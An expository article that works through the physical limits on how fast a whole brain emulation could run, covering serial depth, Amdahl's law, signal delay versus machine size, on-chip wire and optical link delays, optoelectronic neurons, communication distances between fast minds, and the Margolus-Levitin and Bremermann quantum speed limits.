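# Physical limits on how fast a mind-supporting computation can run

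## What it means to run a mind faster

Whole brain emulation is the proposal to copy a particular brain into a computer closely enough that the copy works as the original did. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, reserve the word emulation for a model that produces a brain's behaviour through the same internal causes, down to some chosen level of biological detail. A chatbot trained on someone's diary would not count, because it imitates the output without the mechanism behind it. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but an emulation would not have to run at the original's speed. Neurons work by moving ions and releasing chemicals, and electronic circuits respond much faster than that. How many seconds of brain activity could a machine simulate in one second of real time?

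Published figures for how much faster a mind could run range from about a thousand times to many millions. Figures between a thousand and a million appear in work on emulated minds by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the economist Robin Hanson. Comparisons between brain and computer components give larger ones. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes Bostrom as saying that neurons peak at about 200 Hz (200 firings a second) while a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, a gap of seven orders of magnitude. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) puts the speed advantage of standard computers at up to eight orders of magnitude.

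Such ratios are weak evidence about minds. A neuron combines thousands of inputs before it fires, and no processor does the equivalent in one clock cycle. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* itself warns that clock speed alone does not characterise a processor, and that the brain has no central clock to compare it with. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* explains the eight orders of magnitude partly by the computer's ability to test millions of possibilities in parallel, but parallelism increases how much work is done at once, not how soon each piece finishes. The paper also gives the speed of light as 3 × 10^10 metres per second, which is the value in centimetres per second. Dividing that by the speed of sound, the paper's upper limit for signals in the brain, happens to give about eight orders of magnitude, while the correct value gives six.

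### The speed-up factor

A usable definition of speed-up has to cover the whole system. Let the speed-up factor S be the number of seconds of the original brain's dynamics that the machine runs through in one second of clock time. Every process that takes a time t in the brain must then take t/S in the machine. At S = 1,000, a one-millisecond delay at a synapse (the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another) becomes a microsecond, and a year of the brain's activity takes just under nine hours. At S = 1,000,000, the same delay is a nanosecond and the year takes about 32 seconds.

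The speedup must apply equally to every part of the emulation. Suppose a machine updated its model neurons a million times faster than a living brain does but carried signals between them only a thousand times faster. The signals would arrive late, changing the relative timing of the firings, and the machine would no longer be emulating that brain. To emulate it, the machine would have to slow its neuron updates to S = 1,000.

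A subjective second is one second of the original brain's dynamics, however long the machine takes to compute it. The term does not refer to how long anything feels. Asking how fast a mind can run assumes that a computation can support a mind and that it remains the same mind when the computation runs faster. Philosophers dispute both assumptions, but neither affects how fast the machine can run.

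Speed is always relative. Anders Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), points out that if everything sped up equally, nothing would change. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) considers an agent and its environment. If both speed up at the same rate, they interact as before but faster, whereas speeding up only the agent amounts to slowing down the world around it. At S = 1,000,000, a person who takes half a second to answer a question keeps the emulation waiting for almost six subjective days. A very fast emulation therefore probably needs simulated surroundings that run as fast as it does. Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for the Future of Humanity Institute estimated that a convincing environment would require several hundred trillion operations per second at normal speed, and that requirement also grows with S.

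### Latency, throughput and serial depth

A million emulations of one person at normal speed have the same throughput, or total operations per second, as a single emulation at S = 1,000,000. Both produce a million subjective seconds per second of clock time. Given a million unrelated puzzles that take an hour apiece, both finish in an hour, the copies by taking one puzzle each and the fast mind by solving them in sequence. The results differ for a proof that takes ten years of thinking and in which each lemma depends on the one before. The fast mind finishes in a little over five minutes, but the million copies need ten years because there is only one lemma to work on at a time. The fast mind's advantage is its lower latency, which is the time between the start of a step and its completion.

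(Memory, incidentally, favours the single fast mind. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, reports Hanson's reasoning that an emulation at twice the speed needs about twice the computing power but roughly the same memory. A million copies need a million memories, less whatever they can share.)

Serial depth is the number of steps that must run in sequence because each needs the result of the one before. Sandberg illustrates it with addition. One processor sums N numbers in a time proportional to N. N processors can add the numbers in pairs, then add those sums in pairs, and so on, so the time grows only as log N. Summing a neuron's 10,000 inputs this way still takes about 14 rounds, however many processors are available. Other problems can't be sped up like this. To calculate the paths of three bodies under their mutual gravity, a computer must work out their current positions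 before their next ones.

A brain emulation is partly parallel and partly serial. The machine can update billions of neurons simultaneously within one time step, but it cannot begin the next step until it has the results of the current one.

Amdahl's law puts a number on the consequence. If a fraction f of a job is strictly serial and the rest divides perfectly among N processors, the job runs faster by a factor of

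1 / (f + (1 − f)/N)

which approaches 1/f as N grows and never exceeds it. With f = 0.001, a thousand processors give a factor of about 500, and a billion give just under 1,000.

Real machines also lose time to coordination. In a 2006 simulation of 22 million neurons on an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer, described in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap, performance rose in proportion to the number of processors up to 4,096, but there was a 23% overhead at 8,192. *The performance wall of parallelized sequential computing* (2019) discusses the supercomputer Gyoukou, which entered the November 2017 world ranking with only 2.5 million of its 20 million cores and an effective serial fraction of 1.9 × 10^-7. The paper infers that more cores would have gained nothing. But under Amdahl's formula, if the serial fraction stayed fixed, using all 20 million cores would raise the speedup from about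 1.7 million to about 4.2 million. The inference works only if the serial fraction grows with the number of cores. That is plausible, because more cores need more coordination, but a single ranking entry can't establish it.

S therefore has two upper limits. If a subjective second takes W operations and the machine performs R operations per second, S cannot exceed R/W. If a subjective second takes D steps in strict sequence and the machine needs a time τ for each, S cannot exceed 1/(Dτ). Adding processors raises R but does not reduce D, and it can increase τ because the extra processors take up space and signals have to travel farther to reach them.

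### A reference brain

According to textbooks, the human brain has a mass of 1.4 kg and uses about 20 W, and nerve fibres conduct signals at 0.5 to 120 metres per second, depending on their thickness and insulation. A signal travelling ten centimetres at ten metres per second takes 10 milliseconds, which is a reasonable estimate for long-range delays inside the brain. Most neurons fire far below their 200 Hz peak most of the time. Merkle (1989) assumes about 10 impulses per second in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, and a worked example in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap uses one per second.

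The number of operations per second is much less certain. Merkle estimated it in three ways. Counting synapses (10^15 of them, at 10 impulses per second) gives 10^16. Scaling up from the retina, whose circuits neuroscientists understand relatively well, gives 10^12 to 10^14. The third estimate is an upper limit based on energy. Moving an impulse one millimetre along an insulated nerve fibre dissipates about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so a brain with 10 W available for signalling can do this at most 2 × 10^15 times per second. Merkle treats each of these movements as roughly one synapse operation. He settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

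Three decades later Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and reached nearly the same estimate. He found 10^13 to 10^17 floating-point operations (such as additions and multiplications) per second plausible, thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. The agreement is a bit less reassuring than it looks, since both estimates depend heavily on synapse counts and firing rates. Published estimates also include outliers. The highest in the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap's collection is 10^28, for a proposal that microtubules, protein filaments inside the neuron, do computing of their own.

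The reference brain performs 10^15 operations and erases 10^17 bits per subjective second. The erasure figure is an assumption that allows a hundred discarded bits per operation. For comparison, multiplying two 32-bit numbers and keeping only a 32-bit result discards about 32 bits, not counting intermediate results. We count erasures separately because each one releases at least a minimum amount of heat, known as the Landauer bound.

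### How much detail the machine must follow

Carlsmith estimated how much computation it takes to perform tasks as well as a brain does. That suits an artificial mind, which can reach the same results by a different method. An emulation has to reproduce the original brain's method, and nobody knows how closely. Zanichelli and colleagues call the hardware requirements "radically uncertain" for this reason. The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap estimated the demands at each level of detail. The right-hand column below adds the time each step could take if the emulation ran a million times faster than a biological brain.

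| What the emulation tracks | Time steps per subjective second | Operations per subjective second | Time per step at S = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^2 | 10^15 | 10 nanoseconds |
| Spikes of individual neurons | 10^3 | 10^18 | 1 nanosecond |
| Voltages and currents in parts of neurons | 10^4 | 10^22 | 0.1 nanoseconds |
| States and locations of protein complexes | 10^6 | 10^30 | 1 picosecond |
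| Single molecules | 10^15 | 10^43 | 10^-21 seconds |

The roadmap calls its own counts "quite debatable", but even if one were off by a factor of ten, finer detail would still raise both W and D. More hardware can absorb a larger W but not a larger D, because the steps in D have to happen one after another. An emulation that tracks spikes takes a thousand of these steps per subjective second, and one that tracks molecules takes 10^15.

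An event-driven simulation jumps straight from one spike to the next instead of advancing in fixed time steps. This helps very little in a densely connected network. A neuron with 10,000 inputs, each firing once a second, receives a spike every 0.1 milliseconds on average, which is about the length of an ordinary time step.

In an informal poll on which row of the table is the right one, participants at the workshop behind the Future of Humanity Institute roadmap generally favoured a level of detail between spikes and the concentrations of chemicals inside neurons. Two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two suspected that early emulations would need the detail of protein complexes. Zanichelli and colleagues consider it unrealistic to simulate even a single neuron at the molecular level. Such simulations typically cover picoseconds to nanoseconds, or a few microseconds at best,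 while the ion channels they model can take milliseconds or longer to open and close. The researchers expect molecular work to supply parameters for coarser models instead.

A sensible working range for D is therefore 10^3 to 10^4. W is much less certain. An emulation that has to track voltages and currents would need 10^22 operations per subjective second, compared with 10^15 for the reference brain, and every upper limit that depends on throughput would be ten million times lower.

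### Physical law, ordinary matter and present engineering

How far τ can shrink depends on how much of the machine one is willing to change. In any machine, no signal can travel faster than light, and quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for a system of given energy to move from one distinguishable state to another. Sandberg cites a limit of about 5 × 10^50 operations per second for a one-kilogram computer. At that speed, the computer's contents would resemble a black hole or a small piece of the Big Bang.

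A computer made of ordinary matter faces a much tighter limit because it has to stay in one piece. Sandberg puts this limit at about 10^15 transitions per second for molecular devices, because above that rate the energy involved exceeds the energy of the chemical bonds and the device starts to break up. Individual semiconductor and optical devices can switch in picoseconds, but according to Sandberg, current computers are still about five orders of magnitude slower than ordinary matter permits.

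Which of these limits an emulation reaches makes a practical difference. In the table, a molecular emulation needs 10^15 steps per subjective second, so even at S = 1, with each step somehow done in a single transition, the machine would already be at the point where ordinary matter breaks apart. Only a coarser model or a method of calculation that takes longer steps would help; better chips would not. A spike-level emulation under the same generous assumption would reach S = 10^12. But a real step takes many transitions in a row, if only because of the 14 rounds of addition, and the results must then travel to the neurons that need them, which takes longer the further apart the parts of the machine are.

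## Signal delay and the size of the system

A signal that travels a distance d at speed v arrives after d/v seconds. If the same signal takes a time t in the living brain, an emulation at speed-up S has t/S seconds to deliver it. So

d/v ≤ t/S, which means S ≤ vt/d

This has to hold for every connection in the emulation, and the connection with the smallest vt/d holds back all the others.

### A machine the size of a brain

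If the machine has the same size and layout as the brain, its signals travel the same distances. A nerve fibre that conducts at speed u covers a distance d in time t = d/u, and a machine signal at speed v covers it in d/v, so S can be at most v/u. Hanson (2016) makes this comparison in the chapter *Scales* of *The Age of Em*, a book about a society of emulated minds. Signals on circuit boards travel at about half the speed of light, or 1.5 × 10^8 metres per second. This is 300 million times the speed of the slowest nerve fibres (0.5 metres per second) and 1.25 million times the speed of the fastest (120 metres per second). Hanson rounds the second figure down to a million.

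The lower figure applies to an emulation, because the machine has the least time to deliver the fastest fibres' signals. At S = 300 million, the machine would deliver the slow fibres' signals just in time, but the fast fibres' signals would take 240 times as long as they should.

However, the limit of 1.25 million may be too strict for the inside of the brain. *The largest cognitive systems will be optoelectronic* (Shainline, 2018) gives the speed of signals in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, as about 2 metres per second. Axons (the fibres that carry a neuron's output) can carry signals at more than 100 metres per second if they are thick enough, but the cortex is too densely connected to fit axons that thick. At 2 metres per second the ratio is 75 million, and at the 10 metres per second assumed for the reference brain's long-range connections it is 15 million. Which ratio applies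 depends on the fastest fibres that the emulation has to include.

Engineers also don't have to copy the brain's layout. They could put the parts with the tightest deadlines next to each other, which would shorten d where t is small. A neuron with thousands of partners can't sit next to all of them, though, which limits how much this can help.

### How large the machine can be

The same inequality gives the largest machine for a given S. If the reference brain's long-range delay is 10 milliseconds and signals travel at the speed of light, the longest path is 3 kilometres at S = 1,000, 3 metres at S = 1,000,000 and 3 millimetres at S = 1,000,000,000. The maximum radius is half the longest path, and both halve if signals travel at half the speed of light.

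Volume falls with the cube of length. A ball 3 metres across has a volume of 14 cubic metres, about 10,000 times that of a brain, while a ball 3 millimetres across has about a hundred-thousandth of a brain's volume. Each tenfold increase in S cuts the space for hardware to a thousandth, and that hardware has to do ten times as much work per second.

The machine also has to use the whole 10 milliseconds. An emulation that tracks spikes advances in steps of one subjective millisecond. If every processor waits at the end of each step until all signals have arrived, a signal has one millisecond to travel instead of ten, and at S = 1,000,000 the machine can be at most 30 centimetres across. Letting long-range signals arrive ten steps later, as they do in the brain, restores the full 10 milliseconds.

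Shrinking the machine raises S in proportion, since halving every path halves every delay. Memory sets one limit on this. In a time t, light reaches a distance ct. Sandberg prints this distance as t/c in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, which can't be right because a time divided by a speed isn't a length, although the worked examples (about a foot for a nanosecond, 300 nanometres for a femtosecond) are correct. A ball of radius ct that stores ρ bits per cubic metre holds

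(4/3)πρ(ct)³ bits

and light from anywhere in it can reach the centre within t. If light has to get from any point to any other within t, then ct is the diameter instead, and the total falls eightfold to πρ(ct)³/6. If a reply also has to come back within t, the greatest distance is ct/2.

An emulation's memory needs are uncertain, but if it stores 100 bits for each of the 10^15 synapses in Merkle's count, it needs 10^17 bits. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, quotes an estimate by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler of about ten atoms per bit, or 5 × 10^21 bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, with the 10-millisecond delay, the largest possible ball would hold about 7 × 10^19 bits at S = 10^9, which is ample, but only 7 × 10^16 at S = 10^10, which is slightly too few. Less dense memory gives a much lower limit. Sandberg also cites optical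 memories made from rhodopsin, a light-sensitive protein, which could in theory approach 10^12 bits per cubic centimetre. At that density, 10^17 bits fill a ball 58 centimetres across, and S can't exceed about five million.

Wiring and heat probably stop the shrinking sooner. Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, points out that connections have to leave a chip through its edge or surface, while its circuitry grows with its area or volume. If each subjective second uses the same energy at any speedup S, power grows in proportion to S while the surface of the largest machine that signal delay allows shrinks as 1/S², so the heat through each square metre grows as S³.

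### The best size for a given density

A machine that is too small has too few processors, and one that is too large spends its time waiting for signals. Karp, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Supercomputers as a Continuous Medium*, study this trade-off by treating a computer as a uniform block, with processing power, memory and bandwidth spread evenly through its volume. Leaving out memory traffic, a step that needs w operations and information from the whole block takes

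T = w/(pV) + V^(1/3)/c

where V is the volume, p is the number of operations per second per cubic metre, and the second term is the time light needs to cross. Making V larger shortens the first term and lengthens the second. Karp and colleagues note that using only part of a machine can therefore be faster than using all of it.

Setting the derivative of T to zero gives the volume that minimises T. At that volume, crossing the machine takes three times as long as the arithmetic, and T is proportional to (w/p)^(1/4). So packing 10,000 times as much processing power into every litre makes a step only ten times faster. Markov lists a general bound, due to Fisher, that has the same exponent in three dimensions. A computation that takes N steps on one processor takes at least on the order of N^(1/(d+1)) steps when spread over a machine with d spatial dimensions, which is the fourth root of N for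 d = 3.

For the reference brain, a one-millisecond step takes 10^12 operations. If the machine performs 10^15 operations per second in each litre, it is fastest at a volume of about 160 cubic metres, where a step takes 24 nanoseconds and S is about 41,000. Raising S to a million by increasing density alone would require hardware about 350,000 times denser. But if the machine allows long-range signals their full ten steps to arrive and computes in the meantime, S rises to about 400,000 at the original density, the same gain as making the hardware 10,000 times denser.

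Karp and colleagues applied their model to existing supercomputers, including Frontier and Fugaku. They concluded that some standard calculations, such as the fast Fourier transform, are rapidly approaching the point where the speed of light limits the gains from denser machines.

### Fast parts in a slow whole

Sandberg's blog post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* asks the same question about computers the size of planets. The important quantity in it is the ratio of transmission time to processing time. In the human brain, signals take from a few milliseconds to 100 milliseconds to arrive, and a neuron's cycle takes about 10 milliseconds, so the ratio lies roughly between 0.1 and 10. For a microprocessor Sandberg gets 0.3, assuming nanosecond cycles and signals at a tenth of the speed of light. (The physicist Seth Lloyd uses a similar ratio in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*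 to measure how parallel a computer is; only a black hole comes out as entirely serial.)

In a ball of radius R, a signal takes at most 2R/c to get from one side to the other. The mean distance between two random points is 36R/35, so an average signal needs about half the maximum time. If even the longest trip has to fit into one processing cycle of length t, then

R < tc/2

or tc/4 if the cycle has to include a reply. A nanosecond cycle allows a radius of 15 centimetres, and a femtosecond cycle 0.15 micrometres. A ball with a radius of 6,000 kilometres, a little smaller than the Earth, could complete 25 cycles per second. An emulation has to allow for the longest trip, not the average one.

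A larger system can still work if it consists of small parts that are each synchronised internally and exchange messages more slowly. Sandberg suggests that such a hierarchy could be enormous. The universe might move at a convenient pace for a civilisation of fast minds as a whole, even though it would seem frozen to each member.

Such a system can run many fast minds or one slower mind. Suppose a machine 3 metres across is made of 3-millimetre modules that each run at S = 10^9. A signal takes 10 nanoseconds to cross the machine, which is ten subjective seconds for the modules. If each module holds a complete brain emulation, the machine contains many very fast minds whose messages to each other take up to ten subjective seconds to arrive. If a single emulation is spread over all the modules, its long-range signals take a thousand times too long, and the emulation has to slow down to S =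 10^6.

In the 1999 paper, Sandberg conjectures that more levels of hierarchy could hold much larger minds together, with the slow upper levels experiencing what the lower ones do as if it happened in real time. Human brains react quickly by leaving most of the work to fast low-level systems, while the conscious whole takes hundreds of milliseconds. People still experience themselves as a single mind, and according to Sandberg this remains true even after surgeons have cut the corpus callosum, the main connection between the two halves of the brain.

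Shainline sets the limit at a shorter delay, one oscillation of the network. If a signal takes longer than that to cross the network, the parts can't combine their information into one state. Computers on asteroids several light-seconds apart would therefore form a community, communicating by light as people do by speech.

The designers of an emulation don't have to settle this question, because the emulation must keep the original brain's timing. An artificial mind that isn't copied from a brain has no original timing to preserve, so its designers can build it from modules that run fast even though signals take much longer to cross the whole system. It can then work at a module's full speed on a problem that fits inside that module, but when a problem needs information from the whole system, each exchange takes the crossing time.

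### Why wires on a chip are slower than light

Half the speed of light is realistic for circuit boards and cables. The thin wires on a chip are much slower. To send a signal, a circuit has to charge the wire up to a new voltage, and the wire's own resistance slows the charging. Resistance and capacitance (the charge the wire takes up per volt) both grow with length, so the delay grows with the square of the length. *Analog and Digital Circuit Design in 65 nm CMOS* (2007) gives the approximation

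t = rcL²/2

where L is the length of the wire and r and c are its resistance and capacitance per unit length (this c is not the speed of light).

Shrinking such a wire doesn't reduce its delay. Halving all its dimensions halves the length, but the thinner wire has four times the resistance per unit length, and the two effects cancel. The rule that a smaller machine runs proportionally faster therefore holds for signals that travel at a fixed speed, but not for plain on-chip wires.

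In a plain wire, delay grows with the square of length. Chip designers make it grow only in proportion to length by dividing long wires into short segments joined by amplifiers called repeaters. *Emulating a large memory with a collection of small ones* (2012) estimates a delay of 155 picoseconds per millimetre for wires with optimally placed repeaters on a 28-nanometre chip. Light in a vacuum takes 3.3 picoseconds to travel a millimetre, so these signals move at about 2% of its speed. They need 3.1 nanoseconds to cross a two-centimetre chip, or about six cycles at 2 GHz. At this speed, Sandberg's ratio of 0.3 for a microprocessor becomes about 1.5. If a brain-sized machine used only such wires, the need to speed up signals in the fastest nerve fibres would limit S to about 54,000 instead of 1.25 million.

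Repeaters also take up space and use power. Markov reports that they make up 50 to 80% of all gates in high-performance chips. He says that metal wires can be fast or dense, but not both, because a thin wire has more resistance and a taller or wider one has more capacitance with its neighbours. Modern chips use thin, dense wires for short connections and thick, fast ones for long connections.

New metals could somewhat reduce the delay in thin wires. According to *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026), the delay from resistance and capacitance has become the main limit on the operating speed of modern chips, and copper has serious problems when wire spacing falls below 30 nanometres. Ruthenium has a lower resistivity than copper in very thin layers, so using it would lower r in the formula, but the delay would still grow with the square of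 the wire's length.

The delay in an optical link grows in proportion to its length, not to the square of its length. Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026) explain in *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* that this is the real advantage of optical links, and they call it a misconception that optical computing is faster because light travels faster. In the waveguides that carry it across a chip, light moves at only 0.3 to 0.5 times its vacuum speed, about the same as a signal in a well-designed electrical transmission line. But the delay depends almost entirely on path length and hardly at all on the number of receivers attached. Light crosses a centimetre-sized chip in roughly 100 picoseconds.

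The difference is greatest over long distances. *Attojoule Optoelectronics for Low-Energy Information Processing and Communications* (2016) describes a hypothetical electrical line 60 kilometres long and as thin as an optical fibre. It would take about 30 seconds to charge and could carry about 0.03 bits per second with simple signalling. A fibre of the same dimensions can carry more than 10 billion bits per second.

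An optical link may be slower than a copper wire over short distances, because converting an electrical signal to light and back takes time. *GLOW* (2014), a study of routing for optical links on chips, gives a delay of 11 picoseconds per millimetre for light and 37 for copper wires on long routes. If the two conversions took 100 picoseconds together, the saving of 26 picoseconds per millimetre would make the optical link faster only beyond about 4 millimetres. Optical components are also far larger than transistors, because the wavelength of light limits how small they can be. In an emulation that used them everywhere, signals would travel faster but over longer paths.

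### Networks of optoelectronic neurons

Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology have worked out what this trade-off means for brain-like hardware. They propose artificial neurons that compute with superconducting circuits and send the results as pulses of light. A neuron has thousands of connections, but Shainline estimates that an ordinary electronic circuit can directly drive only about ten outputs. Electronic brain-like chips usually share wires among many neurons, so signals have to queue. Light avoids this because one pulse can split among thousands of receivers.

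Shainline derives the largest useful network from the rhythm of its activity. Two neurons can synchronise if a signal gets from one to the other within a single oscillation. At frequency f, this requires

d ≤ v/f

If each neuron has width w, a flat network of that size contains (v/wf)² neurons, which Shainline calls the neuronal pool. (In three dimensions the exponent is 3.) If synchronising requires a reply, d is halved. A steady train of spikes might eventually synchronise neurons at any distance, but Shainline sets this possibility aside because information that arrives more than one oscillation late is of little use for forming a joint state.

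Shainline tested the formula on the human cortex. With signals travelling at 2 metres per second, neurons 2.4 micrometres wide and an oscillation at 6 Hz, it predicts 19 billion neurons, close to the actual count of about 16 billion. But these oscillations range from 4 to 8 Hz, and the prediction varies with the inverse square of the frequency, so it falls from 43 billion to 11 billion across that range. The test therefore shows little more than that the cortex is about as large as the formula allows.

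If signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum, a network oscillating at 1 MHz could be 300 metres across, with an area of about 10^5 square metres, the size of a large data centre. Compared with the cortex's 6 Hz, 1 MHz corresponds to S of about 170,000. A network oscillating at the brain's 4 to 8 Hz could cover the Earth. In waveguides that carry signals at half the speed of light, the maximum area would be a quarter as large.

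Shainline, Chiles and colleagues (2018), in *Superconducting Optoelectronic Neurons V*, estimate that a network the size of a data centre could contain 100 trillion neurons. They expect a 300-millimetre wafer to hold millions of neurons. At one million per wafer, a single layer of wafers covering 10^5 square metres would hold about 1.4 trillion, so reaching 100 trillion would require many stacked layers.

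Component size greatly affects how fast a single human-sized emulation can run. Shainline estimates that an optoelectronic synapse is about a thousand times wider than a biological one, and that a wafer holds about 200 million of them. At that density, his figure of 1.6 × 10^14 synapses for the cortex would require 800,000 wafers. Laid flat, they would fill a square about 240 metres on a side, and the speed of light would limit network-wide oscillations to about 1.25 MHz. That corresponds to S of about 200,000, well below the 75 million for a brain-sized machine with signals at half the speed of light. Stacking the wafers would recover part of the difference.

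*Circuit designs for superconducting optoelectronic loop neurons* (Shainline, Buckley and colleagues, 2018) describes circuits that would run at 20 MHz, with connectivity comparable to the brain's and 30,000 times its speed. That speedup is roughly the ratio of 20 MHz to 600 Hz, the frequency of the fastest oscillations observed in the brain. Light travels 15 metres during one oscillation at 20 MHz. According to *Phenomenological Model of Superconducting Optoelectronic Loop Neurons* (2022), researchers had by then demonstrated the components but not a complete neuron.

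### How far apart fast minds can be

The speed of light also delays conversations between minds. Hanson calculates that emulations running at a thousand times human speed have to be within 15 kilometres of each other to meet comfortably in virtual reality. Light covers the 30-kilometre round trip in 100 microseconds, or a tenth of a subjective second, which is shorter than a typical human reaction time. For emulations running at S times human speed, the maximum distance is 15,000 kilometres divided by S, which is 15 metres at a million times human speed. Emulations slower than a thousand times human speed could meet anyone in their city without moving.

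Keith Henson, in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space*, allows a signal delay of two subjective seconds for a round trip, as in a slow telephone call. At S = 1,000,000, this limits the distance to 300 metres. Henson imagines a hollow sphere of that diameter in the deep ocean, with minds the size of a coffee cup in a single layer on its surface so that seawater can cool them. At 100 minds per square metre, the sphere would hold about 28 million.

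| S | Longest path inside one mind (10 ms brain delay) | Hanson's meeting distance | Diameter of Henson's community | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 30 m | 150 m | 3 km | 2.8 billion |
| 1,000,000 | 3 m | 15 m | 300 m | 28 million |
| 10,000,000 | 30 cm | 1.5 m | 30 m | 280,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 3 cm | 15 cm | 3 m | 2,800 |

The population falls as 1/S² because the minds cover a surface, and it would fall as 1/S³ if they filled the sphere. Hanson and Henson get distances that differ by a factor of 20 only because they accept different delays, so neither distance is a physical limit on the size of a society. Societies can function with long delays, as empires governed by letter did for centuries.

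At greater distances, even exchanging letters becomes slow. For minds at S = 1,000,000, a message to the Moon and its reply would take about a subjective month. Light takes about 33 minutes to reach the far side of the Earth's orbit and return, so an exchange with a computer there would take 63 subjective years, not the 2,169 that Henson gives. An exchange over ten light years would take 20 million subjective years.

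The last row of the table has a different problem. Henson models each mind as a cube 10 centimetres wide, but at S = 100,000,000 the longest path inside a mind with the reference brain's delays can be at most 3 centimetres. The 2,800 minds in that row would have to be smaller than Henson's cubes or run more slowly.

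## The quantum limit on how fast a state can change

Shrinking a machine shortens its signal delays, but its parts also need time to operate. A gate, the component that performs one logical operation, has to change its physical state. Quantum mechanics sets a minimum time for that change, and the minimum gets shorter as the gate's energy rises.

### Bremermann's limit

Hans-Joachim Bremermann proposed a limit of this kind in 1962. A computer has to represent information physically, and he considered representing it by energy. A machine of mass m has at most mc² of energy to work with. If it can distinguish energies only to within ΔE, it does best to divide its energy among mc²/ΔE separate carriers, each of which holds either ΔE or nothing and so represents one bit. Bremermann took the uncertainty principle to mean that measuring an energy to within ΔE takes at least h/ΔE seconds, where h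 is Planck's constant. Reading mc²/ΔE bits in h/ΔE seconds gives a rate of

mc²/h

or 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. The accuracy ΔE cancels out, so the limit doesn't depend on how the machine works.

Bremermann called this a conjecture. He wanted to show that speed alone would never solve problems with enormous numbers of possibilities. *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics* (Gorelik, 2009) repeats one of his examples. A computer with the mass of the Earth could process about 10^75 bits per second, which is far too slow to try all of the roughly 10^3000 ways of colouring a grid of 100 by 100 squares in black and white.

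The weak step in Bremermann's argument is the assumption that an accurate measurement of energy has to take a long time. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* credits Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm with refuting it. The uncertainty relation limits how fast a system changes, so a state with a small spread of energies takes a long time to become a different state. Critics also objected that Bremermann ignored systems with several states of the same energy, which can carry information without any difference in energy to measure.

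His formula still has the right form. Energy divided by Planck's constant is a frequency, so any limit that depends only on those two quantities must be mc²/h multiplied by some number. Finding that number requires working out how quickly a state can change.

### The two speed limits

Two quantum states are orthogonal if a measurement can tell them apart with certainty. A bit that flips from 0 to 1 goes from one state to an orthogonal one. Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm showed in 1945 that this takes at least

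t ≥ h/4ΔE

where ΔE is now the spread (standard deviation) of the system's energy. This leaves a loophole. A system can have a low average energy but a tiny chance of an extremely high one, which makes the spread as large as one likes and the minimum time as short as one likes.

Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, closed the loophole with a bound that uses the average energy E:

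t ≥ h/4E

The energy counts from the system's ground state, the lowest energy it can have. The proof takes only a few lines. A quantum state is a combination of states with definite energies E_n, each with a probability p_n. As time passes, each component rotates in phase at a rate proportional to its energy. The overlap between the original state and the state at time t is

A(t) = Σ p_n e^(−iE_n t/ħ)

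where ħ is h/2π. The two states are orthogonal when A(t) is zero, which requires both Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) and Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ) to be zero. For any x that isn't negative,

cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x)

Putting x = E_n t/ħ, multiplying by p_n and adding up all the components gives

Σ p_n cos(E_n t/ħ) ≥ 1 − (2/π)(Et/ħ + Σ p_n sin(E_n t/ħ))

When both sums are zero, this becomes 0 ≥ 1 − 4Et/h, and so t is at least h/4E. (The condition that x isn't negative is the reason for counting energy from the ground state.)

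Some systems reach the bound. One example is a system in an equal superposition of the ground state and a state with energy 2E, so that its average energy is E. Its state becomes orthogonal to the original when the two components are half a cycle out of phase, which takes exactly h/4E. After another h/4E, the system returns to its original state.

This example also explains why Lloyd's figure for a kilogram, 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second, is four times Bremermann's 1.36 × 10^50 bits per second. Bremermann's rate is one bit per full cycle at energy mc². In the fastest possible change, the upper component has twice the average energy, which doubles the frequency, and the change takes only half a cycle, which doubles the rate again.

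Lloyd's figure is slightly generous for a long computation, though. A system that flips back and forth between two states can do so at a rate of 4E/h, but Margolus and Levitin show that one passing through a long series of states, all orthogonal to each other, manages only half that, 2E/h. For a kilogram, this is 2.7 × 10^50 per second. (One extra joule adds at most 3 × 10^33 operations per second.)

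*The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics* (2009), by Levitin and Tommaso Toffoli, shows that the two bounds combined are tight, so no stronger bound can be derived from the average energy and the energy spread alone. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies every system that reaches the average-energy bound exactly. A "faithful" state, a random mixture that gives every possible state some probability, never reaches it. Thermal noise tends to produce such mixtures, so warm hardware should always run at least slightly slower than the bound allows.

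E is the energy a gate holds while it changes, and in principle the gate can pass all of it on afterwards. Neither bound requires the gate to lose this energy or determines how much of it turns into heat.

### Lloyd's ultimate laptop

Lloyd applied the bound to an imaginary computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. If all its mass were available as energy, it would have 9 × 10^16 joules and could perform 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second.

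The memory of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer depends on its entropy, which measures how many states it can be in. Lloyd estimated the maximum by treating the kilogram as pure radiation filling the litre. The radiation would have a temperature of 5.87 × 10^8 kelvin and could store 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Real matter at that temperature would include other particles, but they would hardly change the estimate, since even 10,000 times as many kinds of particle would raise the memory only tenfold.

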